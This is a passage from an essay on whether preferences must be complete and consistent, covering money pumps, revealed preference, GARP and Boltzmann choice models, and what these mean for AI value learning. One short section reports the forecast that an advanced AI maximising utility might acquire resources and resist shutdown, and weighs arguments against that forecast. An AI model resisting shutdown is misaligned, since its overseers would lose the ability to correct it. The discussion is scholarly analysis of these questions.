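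Gustafsson has a stronger pump, in which the owner gets up to four offers and accepting one ends the series. The offers are, in order, to keep the egg and pay $1, to keep the egg and pay $2, to swap the egg for the album, and to make that swap and pay $1. An owner who refuses all four keeps the egg and pays nothing. But the owner has no preference between the egg and the album less $1, so they might accept the fourth offer. Refusing the third therefore risks leaving them with the album less $1, with no chance of anything they prefer to the album, so a cautious owner would accept the third. The second offer is then a choice between the egg less $2 and the album, which could go either way. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving them with the egg less $2, with no chance of anything they prefer to the egg less $1, so the cautious owner accepts the first offer and pays $1.

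This works only if the owner judges each offer solely by the options still open. Gustafsson defends that principle by treating what the owner has already given up as a sunk cost. Thornley's rule violates it, because an owner who has refused to pay $1 will remember this and refuse to pay $2, so refusing the first offer is safe. Thornley also shows that the rule never requires an agent to go against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive and it knows the coming offers. The professor, however, could keep the full professorship for free only by turning down an assistant post that they prefer to it.

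A person or a computer program can easily remember an earlier refusal, and doing so does not seem irrational. The money pump is therefore a good argument against cyclic preferences but a weak one against incomplete ones. This also weakens the case for the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. He also concedes that his argument for continuity falls just short of a money pump.

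### Hard choices made by optimisers

Gaps in a person's preferences become a practical problem when a system decides on their behalf. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. In Wang's view, the student might still have had no preference even if he had known exactly how much he could contribute to the fight and how miserable his mother would be without him. Some philosophers think instead that such a student simply doesn't know which option is better. A system could help him by supplying information if they are right, but no forecast would be enough if Wang is.

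A system that maximises a single function can't represent the student's situation. Engineers who want a self-driving car to be safe, comfortable and quick usually score each trajectory on each objective and add up the scores, with weights that they tune in test scenarios. The weighted sum compares every pair of trajectories, so it satisfies completeness even if nobody has a view about the trade-off. An alternative, Pareto optimisation, discards an option only if another is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. But Wang notes that this method could keep both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake as options, although nobody would find that choice hard.

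Wang concludes that agents designed as optimisers cannot identify hard choices. The argument is convincing for a system with one objective function, but less so for one that keeps several and refers a decision to the user when those functions rank the options differently. Wang explores an ensemble as a possible remedy. Researchers took a similar approach when they simulated hundreds of rules for sharing donated livers between American regions. They recorded deaths, transport distances and regional inequality under each rule, and left policymakers to choose among the undominated rules.

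The standard way of learning from comparisons cannot distinguish having no preference between two options from valuing them equally. Suppose a user has no preference between a job near their parents and a job with better research, and picks each about half the time when an assistant asks. A model with one score per option will give the jobs nearly equal scores. If the research job then pays $10 a year more, the assistant will recommend it, even though the user still has no preference between the two.

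### The forecast that advanced AI will maximise utility

Steve Omohundro used the same reasoning in 2007 to predict that a self-improving AI system would remove any pattern in its choices that others could exploit, and would therefore come to maximise expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argued in "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" that an agent whose choices fit no utility function is giving up things it values for nothing. The prediction matters for safety because an agent could pursue many goals more effectively if it acquired resources and resisted shutdown.

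In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that the theorems people cite do not support the prediction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem describes agents who satisfy its axioms and does not cover exploitation. The complete class theorem does cover dominated policies, those for which some alternative does better in at least one situation and never does worse, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Omohundro overlooked completeness, so he took the absence of cycles to imply a full ranking.

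Some readers objected that the title *There are no coherence theorems* goes too far, because any theorem that links avoiding self-defeating choices to some kind of consistency deserves to be called a coherence theorem. That is mostly a dispute about terminology. One commenter made a more substantial objection, that Thornley needs a more compelling case against completeness and has to consider other ways of establishing it. But those who predict utility maximisation need completeness, so it is up to them to argue for it. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Petersen (2023) formalises the idea behind Thornley's rule as a choice rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

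Rohin Shah, in "Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior", accepted that an advanced agent may maximise some utility function but denied that this makes it dangerous. Any behaviour maximises a utility function that gives 1 to the history it produces and 0 to every other history. Even a robot that only twitches maximises such a function. Defenders of the prediction can reply that the argument rules out some behaviour if outcomes are things like money or energy, since an agent that spends money or energy going round in a circle does badly on any function that values what it spends. But they are then assuming that the agent cares about money or energy, which does not follow from the axioms.

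Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite Bales (2023), who argues that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits. If an agent seldom meets anyone like the dean, protecting itself against such people may not be worth the computation. But commercial pressure probably favours some consistency. A company would soon correct a purchasing agent that paid $60 to return to its original contract, but would have little reason to correct one that had no preference between an egg and a photograph album.

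### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers have also tested how well the preferences of existing language models fit a utility function. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty. They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question with the options in both orders to obtain a probability of the model choosing each outcome in the pair.

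They then fitted a Thurstonian model, a form of the hidden-value model that developers use for annotators' choices. Each outcome *x* has a normally distributed utility with mean μx and variance σx². The probability that *x* beats *y* is Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. If *x*'s mean is 1 higher than *y*'s and both variances are 0.5, *x* wins about 84% of the time.

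The fit was better in larger, more capable models. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with a quarter for random answers. The utilities of lotteries also came closer to the expected utilities of their outcomes as models grew. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the growing decisiveness of larger models as a form of completeness, but forced choices are poor evidence of completeness because a model has to print a letter whether or not it has a preference. Testing for gaps in its preferences would require making a small improvement to one option, like the extra dollar.

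The forced choice also affected their most widely discussed result. They fitted a curve to GPT-4o's utilities for saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and calculated that the model would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model about pairs from the same 11 countries, using two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" in every comparison.

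Khan and colleagues conclude that the apparent preferences are largely products of the question format. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly, and they think the forced choices reveal values that the denial hides. Both readings fit the data. A neutral answer could be a polite response that developers trained the model to give, and a forced choice could turn a faint association between words into a ranking of lives. More survey questions wouldn't distinguish these readings. It would help more to test whether a model treats these countries differently when it allocates medical aid, for example.

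Changes in how a question is presented that should make no difference can have large effects too. Khan and colleagues asked five models 180 survey questions, varying the order of the answers and whether the model had to reply with a number or with words. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between the 15 countries whose residents had answered the same questions. Mazeika and colleagues average over the order of the options, which cancels a model's bias towards "A" or "B" but not the effects of other changes in format.

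Utility functions also fit the choices of newer models well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes involving religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted rankings predicted 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every model and topic. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between financial portfolios and found transitivity scores from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000. But models did not always treat two identical portfolios alike. They also violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a third option should not change the relative odds of choosing the first two.

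Models appear less coherent on harder tests. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) argues that a fit to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test, because coherent values should also extend to new cases. It therefore checked whether models' preferences followed the gradation in 100 graded series of statements. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% for coherence and the larger GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), by contrast, used new sets of options and reproduced the finding that coherence rises with capability. Whether more capable models are more coherent therefore seems to depend on the test.

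*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested whether one ranking plus random noise can explain language models' choices. If the noise is the same for every option, a model that picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model tested violated this condition, known as strong stochastic transitivity, on every dataset. The paper's alternative explanation is that a model's answers draw on more than one ranking, much as a group of annotators can produce cyclic preferences even when each annotator is consistent.

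This rules out a single ranking with equal noise, but not the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, which lets the variance differ between options. If A, B and C have means of 2, 1 and 0 and variances of 3.9, 0.1 and 0.1, then A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 99% of the time, but A beats C only 84% of the time. The options still have a single ranking, and the violation comes entirely from the noisy evaluation of A. To decide between several rankings and one unevenly noisy ranking, researchers would have to compare how well each predicts new choices.

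### What a good fit is evidence of

A good fit means that a short list of numbers predicts a model's answers to questions of a certain kind. This regularity could come from a goal that guides the model's actions, from the opinions in its training text, or from training to answer as a helpful assistant would. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared training data explains why larger models have similar utilities.

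There is more limited evidence that these utilities influence what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a particular museum, and the largest models named their highest-utility option just over 60% of the time. That is far above chance with many paintings to choose from, but it tests the models' answers rather than their actions. They also found that a simple linear formula could predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activations. This shows that the model contains the information, but researchers would have to alter those activations and see the model's choices change to show that it uses it.

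Attempts to use models' preferences as incentives have not worked well. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests fitted rankings in behavioural experiments and reports a gap between utility and behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* describes how Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tried to improve models' task performance by appealing to their preferences, with no reliable effect. A person who ranked a holiday in Lisbon above one in Barcelona, and then worked no harder for a ticket to Lisbon, might just be lazy. But if they never acted on any part of the ranking, we would begin to doubt that it described what they wanted.

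Consistent preferences also do not show that a system has learned what people value. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to answer as a simulated citizens' assembly had, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its answers fitted a utility function both before and after the training. A ranking can satisfy the axioms whether it values all lives alike or trades ten American lives for one Japanese life.

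## Revealed preference: what choices can and cannot show

Finding a utility function through lotteries requires asking someone many questions. Economists who study shoppers usually have only a record of prices and purchases, much like the one Sam's assistant keeps. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of demand that required only this kind of record. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the observer can say that they selected the first over the second without knowing what they were thinking. Samuelson later called this revealed preference. His test of consistency, the weak axiom, is that a shopper who buys basket A when B is affordable never buys B when A is affordable.

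Samuelson proposed revealed preference to remove utility, which nobody can observe, from the theory of consumer choice. Other economists turned his idea into a method for recovering utility functions from purchases, and AI researchers have taken up the same approach. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues find it in inverse reinforcement learning and in recommender systems, where many designers assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one the user finds most rewarding.

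### Two shopping trips that fit no ranking

Suppose apples cost $2 and bread rolls $1, and a shopper buys three apples and one roll. The next week the prices are swapped, and the shopper buys one apple and three rolls. Each week they spend $7 and buy more of the more expensive item.

In the first week, the shopper spent $7 on three apples and a roll. The second week's basket, one apple and three rolls, would have cost $5, leaving $2 for two more rolls. If the shopper chooses what they rank highest, they like three apples and a roll at least as much as one apple and five rolls. If they also prefer more to less, they like one apple and five rolls better than one apple and three. So they prefer the first basket to the second. In the second week, the first basket would have cost $5 and left enough for two more apples, so the same reasoning shows that they prefer the second basket to the first.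 These conclusions contradict each other, so no ranking that places more above less fits both purchases.

Without the premise that more is better, every possible record of purchases would fit some ranking, because someone who is indifferent between all baskets can buy anything at any price without contradicting themselves.

The weak axiom covers only conflicts between two baskets. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) also covers longer chains, such as when a shopper reveals a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. Suppose a chain of purchases leads from basket A to basket B, with each basket bought when the next was affordable. GARP requires that A cost at least as much as B on the day the shopper bought B. The shopper in the example violates GARP with a single-step chain, by buying the apple basket when the roll basket was affordable and later buying the roll basket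 for $7 when the apple basket cost $5.

A record either satisfies GARP or doesn't, which is a crude test for someone who slips once in a hundred purchases. The economist Sydney Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index. An affordable basket counts as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent. Lowering *e* discards comparisons until the contradictions disappear, and the index is the highest value of *e* at which none remain. In the example this is 5/7, or about 0.71, because at that value the rejected basket is no longer strictly cheaper than the reduced budget. A shopper with a consistent ranking could have reached the same satisfaction with up to 2/7 less money, and a trader running a money pump could extract the difference.

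### Afriat's theorem

Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite record of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if it fits some utility function that is continuous and increases with the amount of each good. The record fits if the function never scores an affordable basket higher than the one the shopper bought. The function can also be chosen to be concave, so that a mixture of baskets scores at least as high as the average of their scores.

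The proof also shows how to build the function. For each purchase *i*, the observer looks for a utility level u*i* and a positive number λ*i*, the value of an extra dollar on that day. For every pair of purchases *i* and *j*, these numbers must satisfy u*j* ≤ u*i* + λ*i* × (the cost of basket *j* at day *i*'s prices − the cost of basket *i* at those prices). Suitable numbers exist exactly when the record satisfies GARP. The utility of any basket is then the lowest value of the right-hand side across all the days, with that basket in place of basket *j*.

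Suppose the shopper had bought one apple and five rolls in the first week, when rolls were cheap, and five apples and one roll in the second. Each basket again costs $7, but the other would have cost $11, so the shopper never rejected one basket for the other. Writing *a* for apples and *r* for rolls, one utility function that fits these purchases is the smaller of 2*a* + *r* − 7 and *a* + 2*r* − 7, which gives both baskets a utility of 0. Another is the smaller of 2*a* + *r* − 7 and *a* + 2*r* − 5, which gives the first basket 0 and the second 2. The purchases are consistent but don't show whether the shopper likes the second basket better, so an assistant choosing one of the two as a gift would have to guess.

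A record can also satisfy GARP because the budgets made a violation impossible. If prices never change and the shopper's budget grows every month, each month's basket would have been too expensive in any earlier month, so no pattern of spending can violate GARP. A useful test needs budgets that cross, so that each allows some baskets the other doesn't.

### How consistent are people?

Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, ran such a test on 1,182 adults from a panel representing the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person completed 25 rounds online, dividing points between a blue and a red account at an exchange rate that varied between rounds. In each round, the computer then picked one account with equal probability. At the end, it drew one round at random and paid the person €0.25 for each point in the account it had picked in that round.

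The average efficiency index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the contradictions in a typical person's choices. In their online appendix, Choi and colleagues report that 22.8% of the subjects had no violations and that 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold that the economist Hal Varian suggested. Simulated subjects who chose at random averaged 0.659, and all of them violated GARP. People were therefore far more consistent than chance, although for most people no single ranking could account for all their choices. Scores averaged 0.920 among people under 35 and 0.843 among those aged 65 and over.

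Among 517 households, those whose money manager scored one standard deviation higher on consistency in the experiment also had about 18% more wealth, after controlling for income, education and other characteristics. Choi and colleagues take this as evidence of a general ability to make good decisions, but they don't regard consistency as enough for a decision to be good. Someone who puts every point in the blue account gets a perfect score, because a utility function that counts only blue points fits the choices. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever blue points are more expensive, this person could expect to earn more by choosing the other account.

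To catch such choices, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's record, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the index. The average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. The adjustment assumes that an account's colour shouldn't matter to the subjects. That assumption is very safe in this experiment, but it doesn't come from the choices.

*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who choose consistently in an experiment also do so in a shop, as they should if consistency is a general ability. The study used two years of meat and vegetable purchase records from regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China, 1,055 of whom also made 22 choices in an experiment much like the Dutch one. The average consistency index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but customers' scores in the two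 settings were uncorrelated.

The difference between choosing food and choosing money explains only part of this. Chen and colleagues gave another 302 customers three experimental tasks: dividing money between risky accounts, sharing money with a stranger, and buying ham and tomatoes. Scores on the first two tasks correlated at 0.41, and scores on the first and third at 0.31. Within the supermarket, customers who were consistent over one period or group of foods were only slightly more likely to be consistent over another.

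Chen and colleagues also shuffled each customer's spending shares among the occasions, keeping the budgets fixed, to see whether the real order was more consistent than a random one. The real order was more consistent for 77% of customers in the experiment, but for only 23% in the supermarket. Failing this test does not necessarily mean that a customer's preferences are unstable. A customer who always spends roughly 60% on meat, with small random departures, would look random because shuffling nearly equal shares changes very little, even though a simple utility function describes that customer well. They also found that season, time of day, discounts and shopping experience affected consistency in the supermarket. If a questionnaire showed that Sam has stable preferences, an assistant would have little reason to expect the same stability at the café counter.

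### Cycles that a psychologist predicted

The psychologist Amos Tversky set out to produce intransitive choices. He began with a rule that an employer might sensibly use, which is to hire the applicant with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one, since small differences may be measurement error. If three applicants' scores are spaced three points apart and the lower scorers have more experience, the rule produces a cycle. The lowest scorer beats the middle one and the middle one beats the highest, both on experience, but the highest beats the lowest on IQ.

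Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, recreated this structure with five gambles. The prize fell from $5.00 in gamble *a* to $4.00 in gamble *e*, while the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24. He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances only as the black part of a disc, so that small differences in probability would be easy to ignore. He expected people to choose between neighbouring gambles by the prize and between distant ones by the chance of winning.

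Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and the eight whose choices showed signs of this pattern returned for five weekly sessions. Each chose between every pair 20 times. The first student preferred *a* to *b* 15 times, *b* to *c* 17 times, *c* to *d* 16 times and *d* to *e* 17 times, but chose *a* over *e* only 3 times. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that if someone usually picks *x* over *y* and *y* over *z*, they also usually pick *x* over *z*. All the violations were in the direction Tversky had predicted, and they were statistically significant for five students.

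Afterwards, one student described this way of choosing. When asked, he said he didn't think it could lead to intransitive choices, but he wasn't sure. When Tversky explained transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it. This counts against Robbins's appeal to introspection, since the students had clear inner access to their choices and were still wrong about a basic property of them. But Tversky wanted to find out whether reliable cycles were possible, not how common they were, so he had picked students who seemed likely to produce cycles and gambles that would encourage them.

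Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that he found any. They give the example of a student who regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library two times in three, the library over the coffee shop two times in three, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two times in three. She always picks the place nearest to where she is teaching, and she teaches in a different building on each of three days. Her ranking is consistent on any given day, and the cycle appears only when the student pools the days.

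A different test allows for this. It adds how often someone picks A over B to how often they pick B over C, then subtracts how often they pick A over C. If every choice comes from some ranking, the result cannot exceed 1. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C, so each ranking contributes at most 1, and so does an average of rankings. The adviser's choices give 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, which is within the limit. Someone with frequencies of 90%, 90% and 70% would score 1.1 and fail, although those choices look more orderly than hers.

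Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to data from Tversky's study and more than 20 others, and found violations no more often than chance would produce. For Tversky's first student, gambles *a*, *c* and *e* give 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit. But with only 20 choices for each pair, an excess of that size in one trio could easily be luck.

Passing this test is also weaker evidence than it seems. A person whose preferences formed a cycle in one direction half the time, and in the other direction the rest, would pick each option in a pair half the time and pass easily without ever having a ranking. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticises the assumption that people draw a new ranking at random for every choice. He contrasts it with a model in which a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of questions but makes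 occasional errors. Researchers can then examine whole patterns of answers, which are lost in the overall percentages.

If Regenwetter and colleagues are right, the transitivity assumption holds, but that isn't enough for a value learner. The adviser has three rankings, and a system given only her choices could not determine which one applied on a Wednesday. It would also need her timetable, just as Sam's assistant would need information about breakfast.

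### One question, two answers

In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that people's choices between bets can conflict with the prices they put on them. They offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value. In a typical pair, one bet had a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1, while the other had an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. People often chose the safer bet but, when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each one, named a higher price for the bet with the larger prize.

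In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair in which they had chosen the safer one. Only 29 ever made the opposite reversal. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor incentives or confused subjects caused the effect, but it persisted when they repeated the experiment in 1979 with real money and better controls.

A person can choose the safer of two bets but put a higher price on the other without having circular, or intransitive, preferences. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman estimated that intransitive preferences explained only about a tenth of such reversals. Most of the rest came from people overpricing the bet with the large prize, perhaps because naming a sum of money draws attention to the sums they could win. These results contradict the assumption that choosing and pricing measure the same ranking.

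Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude in *Constructive Alignment* that people often construct their preferences while answering, so asking the question partly shapes the preference. They also cite experiments in which people judged a medical treatment more favourably when doctors described its results as survival rates instead of death rates. This matters for training from human feedback, where developers may ask annotators to choose between responses or to rate them. If the two methods produce different rankings, more data from either method will not show which ranking the system should follow.

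The direction of these failures helps show whether they are noise or follow a pattern. An efficiency index can't settle this because it measures only how costly the contradictions are. Random slips should go both ways, but Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects mostly erred in one direction. Choi and colleagues list other possible causes of the violations in their own experiment, including simple rules that people adopt to save effort and unrecorded influences on their preferences. The supermarket results look more like noise. The evidence that anyone has cyclic preferences at a single moment is rather weak, but there is good evidence that people's rankings depend on when and how someone asks. Collecting more choices lets a designer average out random slips, but it doesn't remove a bias in one direction.

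### Menus and commitments

Since the 1970s, the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has raised objections to revealed preference that apply even to people who never make mistakes. A guest at a dinner party might politely leave the last apple in the bowl, but take an apple if there were two. These choices look inconsistent, because adding a second apple reverses the guest's choice between the first apple and nothing. But the guest wants the same thing in both cases, which is to have an apple without rudely taking the last one.

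A defender of the axioms can describe the options more finely. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, so a guest can consistently rank them differently. This is a good reply, but it weakens the claim that choices reveal preferences without further premises. The observer needs to know about table manners to describe the options correctly, and a record of apples taken doesn't include that information. As with money pumps, someone also has to decide which differences between options count.

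In another of Sen's examples, a person would accept an acquaintance's invitation to come over for tea, but would go home instead if the acquaintance offered a choice of tea or cocaine. The person has learned something about the host from the menu that makes tea there less attractive, and no reasonable standard of consistency would require them to ignore it.

Sen also argued that people act on commitments. In "Rational Fools" (1977), he complained that economists use one ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare and actual choices, although these can differ. Suppose Sam has promised to cover a colleague's evening shift, and does so while wishing to be at home. Sam's choice is perhaps evidence of what Sam thinks is right, but it is poor evidence of what Sam would enjoy.

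Daniel Hausman replies in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) by treating preferences as total comparative evaluations, meaning rankings that take account of everything the person considers relevant, including promises. On this view, Sam prefers to cover the shift, so the choice still fits a ranking, but it is no longer a ranking of what is good for Sam. An assistant could use the ranking to predict that Sam will keep promises, and it should probably not try to stop Sam from doing so. But the assistant would be wrong to infer that Sam enjoys evening shifts and arrange more of them.

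### Choices depend on beliefs

Hausman accepts that people have preferences but denies that choices alone can reveal them. Romeo takes poison because he believes Juliet is dead. Anyone who ignored this belief would wrongly conclude that he preferred death to a life with her. Similarly, if Sam walks past the café because Sam thinks it is closed, the assistant may record that Sam turned down a pastry, when Sam would gladly have bought one.

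One way to meet the objection is to infer beliefs from choices as well. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how an observer could recover a person's probabilities and utilities together from enough choices between bets. Someone who prefers a bet that pays $100 if it rains to one that pays $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain is more likely. But this inference assumes that the prize is equally valuable whether or not it rains. If the prize were an umbrella, a person could prefer the first bet even if they thought rain was unlikely. Savage therefore had to assume something about preferences before he could derive the beliefs he needed to work out the rest of the preferences.

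An experimenter can avoid part of the problem by telling people the odds, as Choi and colleagues did. People browsing a video site get no such information. A user who clicks on a misleading headline is choosing the article they expect, so a recommender system makes a mistake if it treats the click as a preference for the actual article.

Johanna Thoma, a philosopher of economics, thinks Hausman's argument shows less than he claims. In "In Defence of Revealed Preference Theory" (2021), she concedes that economists have to refer to some mental states to describe a person's options. Romeo, for example, saw his option as "death, with Juliet already dead". But Thoma argues that once economists have described the options this way, a preference can still be just a pattern in the person's choices. Economists who want to predict choices don't have to take a view on what produces the pattern.

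In "The Case for Mindless Economics" (2008), Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer argued that economics is about choices and that evidence about brains or feelings cannot refute an economic model, because the model doesn't describe either. In their view, economists compare policies by asking which alternatives people would choose, and leave making people happier or improving their goals to therapists.

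Both defences seem sound for predicting choices, but like Friedman's defence of unrealistic premises, they don't help Sam's assistant. A value-learning system is usually supposed to help people when their habits serve them badly, a task Gul and Pesendorfer exclude. Thoma's concession also matters, because someone has to supply the system with the user's view of the options before it can interpret any choice.

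Even when a utility function fits a person's choices perfectly, it does not show how they made them. Chen and colleagues cite work by de Clippel and colleagues (2024), who found that people whose choices fit a utility function often use simple rules that only resemble maximisation. A person who always splits their points equally between two accounts is consistent, but they may have adopted the rule to get through the experiment quickly. The fitted utility function does not reliably predict whether they would keep following the rule if the accounts paid out with unequal probability.

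### Finding mistakes in the record

If people sometimes choose badly, a helpful system needs to know when they do. In "Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences" (2008), Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued that choices can themselves be evidence of error if the observer makes some modest assumptions.

Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row, and someone prefers a bet that pays $10 on tails to one that pays $11 on heads. If they only want as much money as possible, they must think tails is more likely than heads. This belief is false because the coin is fair. An observer can identify the mistake without judging how people should live, and can infer that the person would take the $11 bet if they understood the odds. An assistant that corrected the belief, or placed the better bet for them, would serve the person's own aims.

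The inference holds only if the person doesn't enjoy betting on tails for its own sake. A gambler who likes backing tails after a run of heads may give up a dollar for the pleasure. This is a minor worry for most financial bets, but the method becomes less useful as the stakes become more personal. A smoker who wants to quit may know the health risks precisely, so correcting their beliefs would not settle whether the smoking or the wish to quit is the mistake.

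In "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare without guessing at a true utility function. They divide a choice situation into the available options and the conditions under which the person chooses, such as the time of day or the order of options on a form. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, under any conditions. Suppose Sam buys a pastry when choosing at the counter and soup when ordering the night before, and never picks stale bread when either is available. Then the pastry and the soup are both better than the bread, but the method does not rank the pastry against the soup.

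Rankings of this kind cannot form a cycle as long as people always choose something, even if their choices between pairs do form cycles. If A were unambiguously better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, then someone offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would be ruled out by another.

Because the method is so cautious, it often yields no recommendation. One odd choice under unusual conditions is enough to remove a comparison. Tversky's first student chose every gamble over every other at least 3 times in 20, so the rule, applied strictly, would rank none of the five. Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to discard choices made under conditions that interfere with understanding, for example when the person has misread the options. This recovers some comparisons, and it seems quite reasonable when there is independent evidence of a misreading. But it also reintroduces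 judgement. The original disagreement about Sam becomes a disagreement about whether to discard the choices made at the counter, because the smell of baking is distorting them, or those made the night before, because Sam isn't yet hungry.

### Is there a rational agent underneath?

Many behavioural economists go beyond Bernheim and Rangel and try to reconstruct what a person would choose without errors. In their 2016 article "Preference purification and the inner rational agent", Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticise this "preference purification" for treating a person as a rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. In this model, the inner agent has complete and consistent preferences, but lapses of attention, memory or self-control distort how the person's choices express them. The economist's task is then to remove the distortion. A value-learning system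 that fits a reward function together with a model of human bias has the same structure.

Suppose a customer takes cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front of the display, and fruit when it puts fruit there. Economists who purify preferences assume that the customer has an underlying preference between cake and fruit and that the display interferes with it. Infante and colleagues object that no psychological theory supports this assumption. With perfect information, unlimited attention and complete self-control, the customer would know exactly how the cake tastes and what it does to their health, and could carry out whatever they decided. But none of these abilities determines how much they should care about taste compared with health. If the display determines the choice in ordinary life, it might still do so for someone who reasons perfectly.

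This is a strong objection to assuming that a complete ranking always exists, but a less convincing one to correcting any mistakes at all. Hausman replied in 2016 that one can identify particular errors without believing in an inner rational agent. Someone who orders the fruit salad because they think it contains no nuts, when it does, has made a mistake by their own standards, and others can warn them without knowing how they would rank every dessert.

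Hausman's reply works because the diner wants to avoid nuts, would readily say so, and made a choice that doesn't serve that aim. We know of no such aim for the customer in front of the cake. An assistant could ask what they want, but on Kanwal and Tran's account the question might influence the answer, just as the display does. If the assistant also decides which dessert to list first, it will help produce the choices it learns from.

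## Treating inconsistency as random error: the choice model behind preference training

An assistant that learns from Sam's choices will probably find some that fit no single ranking. Designers usually still assume that Sam has a fixed ranking of options, but they add a random error to each choice. Under this model, Sam can always prefer pastries and still buy one on only seven days out of ten. The three exceptions help the assistant estimate how strong the preference is, because a stronger preference would produce fewer of them.

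The usual formula for this is Boltzmann rationality, named after a distribution in physics. The probability that a person chooses option *x* is exp(β × U(*x*)), where U(*x*) is the utility of *x*, divided by the sum of that expression over all available options. The number β is the rationality parameter. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, a β of zero makes every option equally likely, and as β grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best one. Economists and psychologists arrived at this formula from different starting points, so they interpret the noise differently.

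### McFadden's unseen reasons

Daniel McFadden set out the economists' version in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). He later recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he had wanted a practical way to apply older ideas about varying tastes to choices between separate alternatives.

In a random utility model, option *i* is worth u*i* + ε*i* to a person, who chooses the option with the highest total. The observer can estimate u*i* but cannot see ε*i*, which stands for everything else that affects the choice. To get a simple formula, McFadden assumed that the ε terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve in which the probability of a value below *x* is exp(−e^(−*x*)).

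For option *i* to win with a total of *t*, its disturbance must be *t* − u*i* and every other option must have a total below *t*. Multiplying the probability density of the first by the probabilities of the others gives e^(u*i* − *t*) × exp(−S × e^(−*t*)), where S is the sum of e^(u*j*) over all options. Integrating over every *t* leaves e^(u*i*) / S, which is the Boltzmann formula with β equal to 1. If the disturbances are σ times as large, every u in the formula becomes u/σ, so β is 1/σ.

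Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in this derivation, the person always takes the option that is best for them at the time, and the choice looks random only to someone who cannot see ε. Sam's hunger could be an ε. But many AI researchers use the same formula to describe people who sometimes choose badly, and it fits equally well whether the three days without a pastry were errors or days when Sam wasn't hungry.

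Rawat and Rust also cite a derivation by Matějka and McKay (2015), in which people must spend time or attention finding out how good their options are. If that effort is measured in the right way, their choices follow a similar formula. Some of the choices are mistakes, but reasonable ones, because avoiding them would have taken more effort than it was worth. Robbins had much the same idea in mind when he wrote about not bothering.

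### Luce's constant odds

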